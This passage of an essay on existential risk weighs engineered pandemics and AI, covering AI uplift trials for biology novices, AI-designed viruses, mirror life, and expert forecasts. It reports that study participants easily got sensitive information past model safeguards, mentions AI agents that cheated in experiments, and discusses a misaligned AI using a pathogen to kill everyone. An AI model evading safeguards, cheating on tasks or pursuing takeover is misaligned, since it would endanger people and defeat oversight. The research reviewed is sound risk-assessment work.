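1. Reach: the disease infects people almost everywhere, including those who live far from cities and travel routes.
2. Lethality: it kills nearly everyone it infects, with hardly anyone resistant to it.
3. Failure of countermeasures: quarantine, treatment and vaccines fail in every country, because success in a single one would save the species.
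4. No surviving isolated groups: people on remote islands, at polar stations and in communities that avoid outsiders catch the disease too, or die of something else.
5. No recovery: the few who remain are too scattered, or too poorly equipped, to form a lasting population.

Known diseases fall well short of the second condition. Among diseases that spread easily between people, the deadliest recorded outbreaks killed around 90 per cent of patients and stayed local. The fourth condition also looks hard to meet. In 1918, American Samoa closed its harbour and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

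The five conditions are related, so it would be a mistake to give each a small probability separately and multiply them. Each probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met, as with Carlsmith's premises about AI. A disease bad enough to defeat medicine in one country would probably defeat it in many. If no vaccine ever came, isolated groups would have to stay isolated for years instead of months, perhaps without fuel or spare parts.

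Famine and war might kill many survivors of the disease. Sceptics doubt that they would kill everyone left, because a country that had lost most of its people would struggle to fight a war, and the food in its warehouses would last the survivors longer. But that food would still have to reach people, and modern supply depends on drivers and on the staff of power stations and refineries.

An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would require far fewer deaths than extinction, so it may be more likely. Its likelihood is also much harder to judge. Europe recovered from the Black Death, but it had functioning neighbours, and industrial societies have never all failed at once. Survivors would inherit libraries, tools and domesticated crops, but people would already have extracted the most accessible minerals and oil.

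A pandemic could also kill a billion people without ending civilisation or fully meeting any of the five conditions. Such a pandemic would be a global catastrophe, and there are obvious reasons to prevent one that don't depend on concern for the far future.

### Accidents, state programmes and terrorists

An engineered pathogen could escape by accident, a government could develop one as a weapon, or a terrorist group or lone individual could try to make one.

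People can release a pathogen without intending harm. In 1977 an influenza strain nearly identical to one that had vanished about twenty years earlier reappeared and killed an estimated 700,000 people. Many virologists think a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial brought it back. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

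States have put more money and expertise into biological weapons than anyone else. Japan used them against Chinese cities in the Second World War. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Even so, it's hard to see why a government would want a disease that could kill its own people along with everyone else's. It might serve as a deterrent, but less well than nuclear weapons do, because a government that proved it had a new pathogen would help its rivals prepare for it. A nuclear power can test a bomb to show what it has, and its rivals can still do little to protect themselves. A deliberate release by a state therefore looks unlikely, though a state programme could still accidentally release a pathogen that its leaders never meant to use.

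Terrorists have killed few people with biological weapons. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched a database of terrorist incidents and found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed 9 people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one attack in 1984, when members of a religious movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Five of the deaths came from the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001.

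Very few groups have wanted mass death for its own sake, and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo is the most telling case. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who preached the end of the world. Its members tried to use biological weapons but failed because the biology was too difficult. They then turned to a chemical weapon and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

The record is good evidence that biological attacks have been rare and hard to carry out, but much weaker evidence about the worst that could happen, because a few extreme events can account for nearly all the deaths from a cause. From 1970 to 2019, the two newly discovered coronaviruses that caused severe outbreaks, SARS and MERS, killed fewer than 2,000 people between them. The next, which caused COVID-19, killed more than seven million by official counts alone. The database also leaves out state programmes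 and most accidents, and it covers a period when would-be attackers needed skills that few of them had.

Ord worries about those skills spreading. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a dangerous pathogen if they could. If 10,000 people have the ability, the chance that such a person is among them is about one in a thousand. If ten million have it, we should expect one. Critics reply that the same spread of knowledge produces more people who can detect, treat and prevent disease, and that far more researchers work on curing diseases than on causing them. Both effects are real, but one attacker can act without anyone's agreement, while defenders have to invent a defence, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people.

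### The warning about mirror life

The clearest scientific warning of a biological danger on this scale concerns mirror life, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form for its main building blocks, and mirror life would use the opposite form throughout.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of humans, other animals and plants, because immune systems often recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules. The bacteria might also escape the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and so spread through the environment.

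An island can keep out sick travellers during a pandemic, but isolation would offer much less protection from a mirror bacterium that lived in soil and water and also attacked crops and livestock. Adamala and colleagues feared that the harm could be irreversible, but they thought the ability to make such a bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

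They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that doing so would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. In 2025, scientists discussed the warning at several international meetings, and many attendees endorsed its central recommendation. That same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror organisms.

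Researchers agree less on how far the restrictions should go. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may make useful medicines, so some chemists object to limits on work that stops well short of creating a living cell. It is also uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would thrive outside a laboratory. Testing this by experiment would be reckless, so the case for caution has to rest on what biologists can infer from ordinary organisms.

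Mirror life provides some support for the idea that people could create a biological threat unlike anything evolution has produced. But scientists identified this threat many years in advance and largely agreed not to create it, which is evidence against the view that research will continue until it causes a disaster.

### How much AI helps beginners

AI could change the biological threat by giving more people access to expert knowledge and by giving experts better design tools. Most published experiments study the first effect by comparing novices who can use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with novices who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

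LLMs can make novices much more accurate on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices sets of difficult biology problems. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

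The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The LLMs often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices were not using the tools as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

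Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either LLMs or only the internet for eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

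With so few successes in either group, the trial could not detect a modest benefit, though there were signs of one. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant, and its members tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs may have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

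The result surprised people who follow the subject. Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the LLM group to succeed.

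In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with mid-2025 models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. A more common explanation for the failure is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a text. If that were the only cause, better chatbots would make little difference. But models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same questions, so the failure of mid-2025 models is limited evidence about what current ones can do for a beginner.

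The UK government's AI Security Institute had already reached a less reassuring conclusion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. These findings conflict with the 153-person trial less than they may seem to, because a novice who succeeds at one hard task may still be unable to complete a whole series of them unaided.

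Companies' own tests tend to be much smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans, but did no laboratory work, using either the AI company's new model or an existing Chinese one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small, one participant was an outlier and the findings were not statistically significant. Such a study could miss a substantial effect.

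GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* points out that even good trials may overstate or understate AI's real-world effects, and nobody yet knows which. Study participants have a well-equipped laboratory and no police to worry about, but they may care less about succeeding than a committed attacker would.

A more basic objection, from the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that studies of beginners test the people furthest from being able to cause a catastrophe, while AI would help experts reach a dangerous level first. This seems right for existential risk in particular. A beginner who recreated a known virus might cause a terrible outbreak, but a disease that met the conditions for extinction would have to be unlike any known one, and creating it would require new research. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though it thinks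 these will be substantially harder to design.

### Viruses designed by AI

The design tools are trained on biological data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, unlike the chatbots in these trials. In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which scientists used one of these tools to design whole viruses, then grew them in the laboratory.

Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that researchers at the Arc Institute in California and Stanford University trained a model called Evo on about nine trillion letters of genetic code. Evo learned which sequences of letters are likely to follow one another, much as a language model does with words. The researchers then trained it further on one well-studied virus and thousands of its relatives, and used it to generate new genomes. They made 285 of the genomes, and 16 produced working viruses.

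All 16 viruses infect only *E. coli* bacteria and pose no threat to people. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus the researchers used as a model. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that they could also kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The researchers hope that such viruses could treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

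As a precaution, the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of Evo's training data, along with similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, praised this but warned in an accompanying article that others could partly undo the exclusion. They said it was unclear how easy that would be.

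These viruses are far from causing a human pandemic. The virus that Evo learned from has 11 genes, and scientists have studied it for nearly a century. The Oxford protein chemist Oliver Crook told Zimmer that the new viruses were not radically new creations and relied on the same biology as natural ones. Nobody yet knows whether the method would succeed as often with other groups of viruses. Growing a virus in a dish of bacteria also doesn't test how it would fare against immune systems, quarantines and vaccines.

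However, until the researchers first released their results in September 2025, a sceptic could say that no AI had designed a complete working virus. Rules written for known organisms are also awkward to apply to new ones. As Hanke asked Zimmer, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that combining design tools with chatbots could also create abilities that are not apparent when developers test each one separately. A general AI agent might operate a specialised tool for someone who could not have used it alone. Much of the reassurance from the novice trials depends on the distinction between helping beginners and helping experts, which such an agent would blur.

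### What an AI company saw its users doing

Experiments show what AI could do for someone with bad intentions, but not whether such people are using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, offered the first public evidence of this kind from an AI company, as far as Anthropic knows. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work on viruses or toxins that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The researchers were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and they hid their location.

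Anthropic does not claim that any of these working scientists meant harm, and research that could make a pathogen more dangerous can also lead to a vaccine. Claude's contribution ranged from organising documents to real help with research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

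Some outside experts who read the findings before publication went further. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may be right, but the published evidence doesn't prove it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether one of the most worrying projects, planned at a military institute, was meant to produce a weapon.

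Even researchers inside a weapons programme may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The five cases suggest that state-supported laboratories, which already have skilled staff and equipment, want help from the best AI models. None of the cases involves the kind of lone amateur that the novice trials were designed to imitate, and they contain no evidence that anyone sought human extinction.

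### Whether biology sets a limit

News in 2026 revived the debate about how dangerous an AI-designed virus could be. Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses computationally and develops AI for protein design, thinks people greatly exaggerate the danger. Belshaw quotes his essay at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that somebody might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he is "quite confident" that an attack that kills millions is not a concern for at least another few decades.

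Wilke's main reason is that viruses face trade-offs. More lethal viruses generally spread less easily, and he sees no reason to think that AI could get round this. Scientists haven't done the basic research needed, and an AI system cannot replace the long and expensive experiments with more reasoning. Wilke compares the belief that it could to religion.

He also thinks that the virus that would kill the most people is much less lethal than the kind people picture, because a virus that kills most of its victims alarms everyone and provokes a strong response. He considers COVID-19 close to the worst case, and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

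If Wilke is right, an engineered virus could not meet the conditions for reach and lethality together, and the other conditions would hardly matter. His point about experiments is strong, since even a very intelligent AI system would lack data that nobody has collected. It is less certain that the trade-off between reach and lethality is a permanent limit. It is a pattern in viruses that evolved, and evolution is not directed at breaking it. Wilke says only that it has held "to date" for bird flu. His confidence also extends only a few decades, whereas Ord is concerned with a century of improvements in biotechnology.

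People who think engineered pathogens could cause extinction tend to start from AI that surpasses any human scientist. Such a system might run many experiments quickly, perhaps in automated laboratories, and discover principles that human biologists have missed. If it were also misaligned, it could have a motive to kill everyone, which almost every government and terrorist group lacks. The pathogen would be the AI's means of doing so, so this argument depends mostly on the previous section's claims about AI takeover, and someone who doubts those claims has little reason to accept it.

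Jason Kaelber, who studies how viruses move between species and uses AI in his research, thinks both sides of the debate are making it harder to prepare. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), he rejects the idea of a superintelligence inventing a virus that ends civilisation. He also thinks the dismissiveness of biologists such as Wilke makes people complacent.

Kaelber himself thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and could let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in harmful ways. He notes that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that would once have taken far too long. But he says the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that anyone making one would still need physical supplies.

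He concludes that the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and that the best protection is being able to stop outbreaks of known viruses. He thinks slowing chatbot development would reduce the threat from biology less than the threat from hacking, because chatbots are not the main tools for biological design. He expects biological design tools to produce cures before they do harm.

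Kaelber's position fits the evidence from 2026 best of the three. The Evo study showed that AI can design working viruses, but these were closely related to a natural virus. The laboratory trials are compatible with a modest, possibly growing effect on beginners. None of this shows that anyone could produce a disease that met the conditions for extinction. But his forecast is about the near term, and it doesn't rule out later threats of a different kind. The best-described example is mirror life.

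Wilke and Kaelber disagree about AI more than about defence. Wilke wants continued surveillance for new diseases, routine vaccination, research into faster vaccines and antiviral drugs, and cleaner indoor air, all of which would help against a pathogen from any source. Steph Guerra, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sees the Evo study as a reason to hurry. She argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that there is still time to build several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable.

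## Estimates of the two risks and what they rest on

No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from how often it has occurred, as an insurer can with house fires. Estimates have to rely on indirect evidence: how long humanity has survived, models that break a disaster into steps, surveys of experts, and tournaments in which forecasters try to persuade one another.

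*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a review of how researchers estimate existential risks, recommends borrowing techniques from conservation biologists, who question experts in a structured way, and from intelligence analysts, who have become good at forecasting. But the analysts have succeeded with events in the near future, where they soon learn whether they were right.

### How long humanity has survived

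Extinction risk from natural dangers is the easiest to put an upper limit on. As the previous section explained, humanity would almost certainly not have survived this long if that risk were even 1 per cent per century, and the same calculation can test smaller risks. If the chance of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord takes *Homo sapiens* to be about 2,000 centuries old, a more cautious figure than the 300,000 years in the previous section. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, humanity would have had about a 14 per cent chance of lasting that long, and with 0.01 per cent, about 82 per cent.

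The record therefore makes 0.1 per cent look rather high, but we can't use it to distinguish 0.01 per cent from zero. Ord concludes that the total is probably below one in 2,000. The argument also covers undiscovered natural dangers, since humanity has survived those too.

Only a surviving species can look back on its own record, so ours may owe something to luck and understate the risk. Ord also uses evidence of how long similar species have lasted, which is less affected by this problem. For most of those 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to lose, so the record limits estimates of extinction risk much more tightly than estimates of the risk of an unrecoverable collapse.

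The record of human survival is nearly useless for estimating the risk from new technology. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. Even if these weapons carried a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity in each century, the odds of surviving this long would have been better than even. People have never lived alongside AI that surpasses them at everything, so that risk has no record to draw on.

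### Estimates that multiply steps

When a catastrophe has no historical record, people can try to break it into parts that are easier to judge. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives his figure for AI, 10 per cent. Carlsmith's six premises, covered earlier, gave about 5 per cent before he raised his estimate.

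The arithmetic is only as reliable as the judgements that go into it, but people can use it to see where they disagree. Someone who accepts Ord's 50 per cent but sees only a 2 per cent chance of losing control would estimate the risk at 1 per cent.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did something similar for biology in 2017. One of their models covers pandemics that might come from research on especially dangerous pathogens. They put the yearly chance of such a pandemic at between 0.016 and 0.8 per cent, then multiplied it by an assumed one in ten thousand chance that it would be an existential disaster. Over a century, this gives between 0.00016 and 0.008 per cent. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is at least 400 times higher, though it also covers weapons programmes and terrorism. Changing the assumed chance of existential disaster to one in a hundred would raise Millett and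 Snyder-Beattie's whole range a hundredfold.

### The main figures

Most published estimates come from asking people. In 2008, researchers at Oxford informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The table gives each group's median answer, with half the answers above it and half below.

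| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Any cause | AI | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 19% | 5% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Extinction (wording unclear) | A century | – | – | 0.00016–0.008% (research only) | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
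| XPT experts in each field, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) | By 2100 | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction (under 5,000 people left) | By 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years or no limit | – | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | – | – |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% | – | – | – |
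| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 15% if AI progress is rapid | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the estimates cover different outcomes. Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, while several others cover only extinction. The 2026 panel of AI experts considered a disaster from which humanity could recover. Its question would also exclude a takeover in which AI disempowered everyone but killed few people.

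The estimates made before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, at least for AI, because the technology has changed so much. Ord reconsidered his in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers. He had rounded most of the original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed much. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

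Ord weighed the successful development of COVID-19 vaccines within a year against weak spending on preparation for the next outbreak. He welcomed governments' new interest in AI but worried about the race between large companies. He was also somewhat reassured that the leading AI systems were language models, which are not inherently agents that pursue goals. That reassurance is now weaker, because developers routinely turn language models into agents, like the ones that cheated in Vaid's experiments.

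Ord also warned readers of his book not to treat the numbers as precise, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put the AI risk between about 3 and 30 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a generally admiring commentary, finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that Ord never specified what "unaligned AI" covers. He might have meant only AI systems that seize control, or also a slow loss of human influence and deliberate misuse of AI.

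### What AI researchers were asked

AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15 per cent took part. Each participant received one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent for the version about future AI advances causing this, 5 per cent for the version with "within the next 100 years" added, and 10 per cent for the version about human inability to control AI causing it.

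These answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI and so can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Different people answered each version, but the same pattern had appeared in 2022. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The choice of average also matters, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean for the first version to 16.2 per cent.

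Wording has an even larger effect on questions about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that estimates from the same survey differed by more than 69 years depending on how the question described AI that could do human work.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the organisers gave some people examples of very unlikely events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. Perhaps people who want to say "possible but very unlikely" write 1 per cent when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

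AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey argues that the same is probably not true of AI researchers, whose 5 per cent would otherwise mean very little. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of highly capable AI also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who hadn't, which would be odd if the numbers came from confusion about small probabilities. But nobody seems to have tested the effect on AI researchers directly.

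### Who chooses to answer

People who fear AI may also be more likely to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. The best evidence that this worked is that the median was also 5 per cent among researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

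The researchers know about AI, but there is no sign that they are unusually good at forecasting. AI Impacts acknowledges that their predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that some respondents were probably thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, so "a 5 per cent risk of extinction" is a poor summary of what they said. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different objection, that attention to speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This objection is about priorities and doesn't bear on whether the 5 per cent figure is accurate.

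Other groups answer very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5 per cent when people at a Harvard University event were asked an adapted version of the first question before the event began. The slightly different wording and advances in AI in the meantime may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are also not typical. Nor are the leaders in existential risk and AI safety who gave a median of 25 per cent in February 2026. Only 59 people agreed to make their answers public, and most had presumably chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high.

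The latest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question previously put to AI researchers. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than experts give. The models learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes the earlier surveys, so their agreement may largely reflect what people had already published, and it would be a mistake to count their answers as 241 separate opinions.

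### Why debate did not bring the forecasters together

The tournament was designed to improve on ordinary surveys by having people explain their predictions. From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters made predictions, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded, but few people changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

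People who weigh evidence carefully should move closer together after sharing it for four months. The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. This is easier when nobody will find out who was right for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

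The format may be partly to blame. Participants who discussed the results online recalled exchanging written comments instead of talking, and one said replies sometimes took more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The groups also differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

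People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. The dangers are partly connected, which may explain some of this pattern, but it also suggests that some people are more inclined than others to believe that civilisation is fragile. Reading more about AI would not settle that disagreement.

A later project brought sceptics about AI risk together with people concerned about it, and again neither side moved much. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. The organisers looked for near-term events that might settle the matter, but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by about one point. The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years and a broader range of disasters, including a major fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median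 of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do great harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of 38 short-range questions out of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

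This is a weak reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of AI risk, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The most accurate participants did not lean towards any particular view of long-term risk.

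### The 2026 panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026, that covers two scenarios for the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

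The median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1 per cent if progress was slow and 5 per cent if it was rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 per cent. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous, because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold of 10 per cent of humanity, and its AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12 per cent. Estimates are therefore not clearly higher after four years of striking progress, though the two panels had different members and the tournament recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

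Experts on the new panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI and the rest to causes that don't involve AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30 per cent. Some panel members thought the division made little sense, because they expected AI to have some role in almost any future disaster.

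### Whether the biological figures have enough support

Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens are less well supported than those for AI. In Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the experts' estimate of 1 per cent is a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent. But only seven biological experts completed the final survey, so their median is one person's answer. They also gave no written reasons that outsiders could check, because the organisers feared that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might be dangerous.

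The experts' other answers make the 1 per cent harder to interpret. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. They may have expected the danger to come later in the century, or from a laboratory accident. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of something the detailed questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimate to the ways a disaster could happen.

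Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, makes a similar complaint about Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. He went through all the evidence *The Precipice* offers for it and found facts that sceptics already accept. Laboratories do leak, but the worst outcome modelled in a thousand-page report for the US government on the riskiest kind of research was 80 million deaths. The Soviet Union did employ thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but one expert he quotes believes they never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also rejects Ord's claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity.

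He also objects to the figure for natural pandemics. Ord has shown that the risk is low, he argues, but the survival record would look the same if it were one in ten billion instead of one in 10,000. Other critics add that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world for a very long time, so anyone who predicts it again should have strong evidence.

Readers of Thorstad's article replied that he was asking for evidence that could not yet exist. Ord's estimate covers a century, and nobody can yet observe what amateurs will be able to do with the biology of 2085. Thorstad also argued that even 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. One reader answered that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which would be far deadlier.

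Both replies are fair, but they show only that the risk could be high, not why it should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000. Ord's main reason, the difference between deliberate design and evolution, supports a higher figure for engineered pandemics than for natural ones but doesn't show how much higher. Thorstad has the stronger argument about Ord's number, but the lack of a good argument for 1 in 30 is not evidence for the tiny probabilities he mentions, such as one in ten billion.

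### What the numbers can support

Humanity's survival so far supports an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, but estimates of the risks from new technology differ by more than an order of magnitude. Ord's figure for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters'. His figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times theirs, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for dangerous research is lower still. Ord defines the outcome more broadly, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

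The ranking is more consistent. Wherever the table has figures for all three risks, AI ranks highest, followed by engineered pathogens and then natural ones. But these sources did not reach their views independently. Before giving their own estimates for AI, tournament participants received a list of seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. The ranking also becomes unreliable when other dangers are included. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

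Surveys can still correct false impressions. AI Impacts points out that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that survey answers from thousands of researchers have now shown otherwise. Repeated surveys can also show whether opinion is changing. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament, compares them to the regular surveys that economists use to track inflation expectations.

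The standard argument depends on the risks being worryingly high, and for AI even the superforecasters' estimate may be enough. With eight billion people alive, their 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and their 0.01 per cent for engineered pathogens amounts to 800,000. Ord's claim that humanity cannot survive many centuries like this one depends on much higher estimates. Humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 16 per cent if the risk were 1 in 6 every century, but about 90 per cent if it were 1 per cent.

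## What would be lost, for people alive today and for future generations

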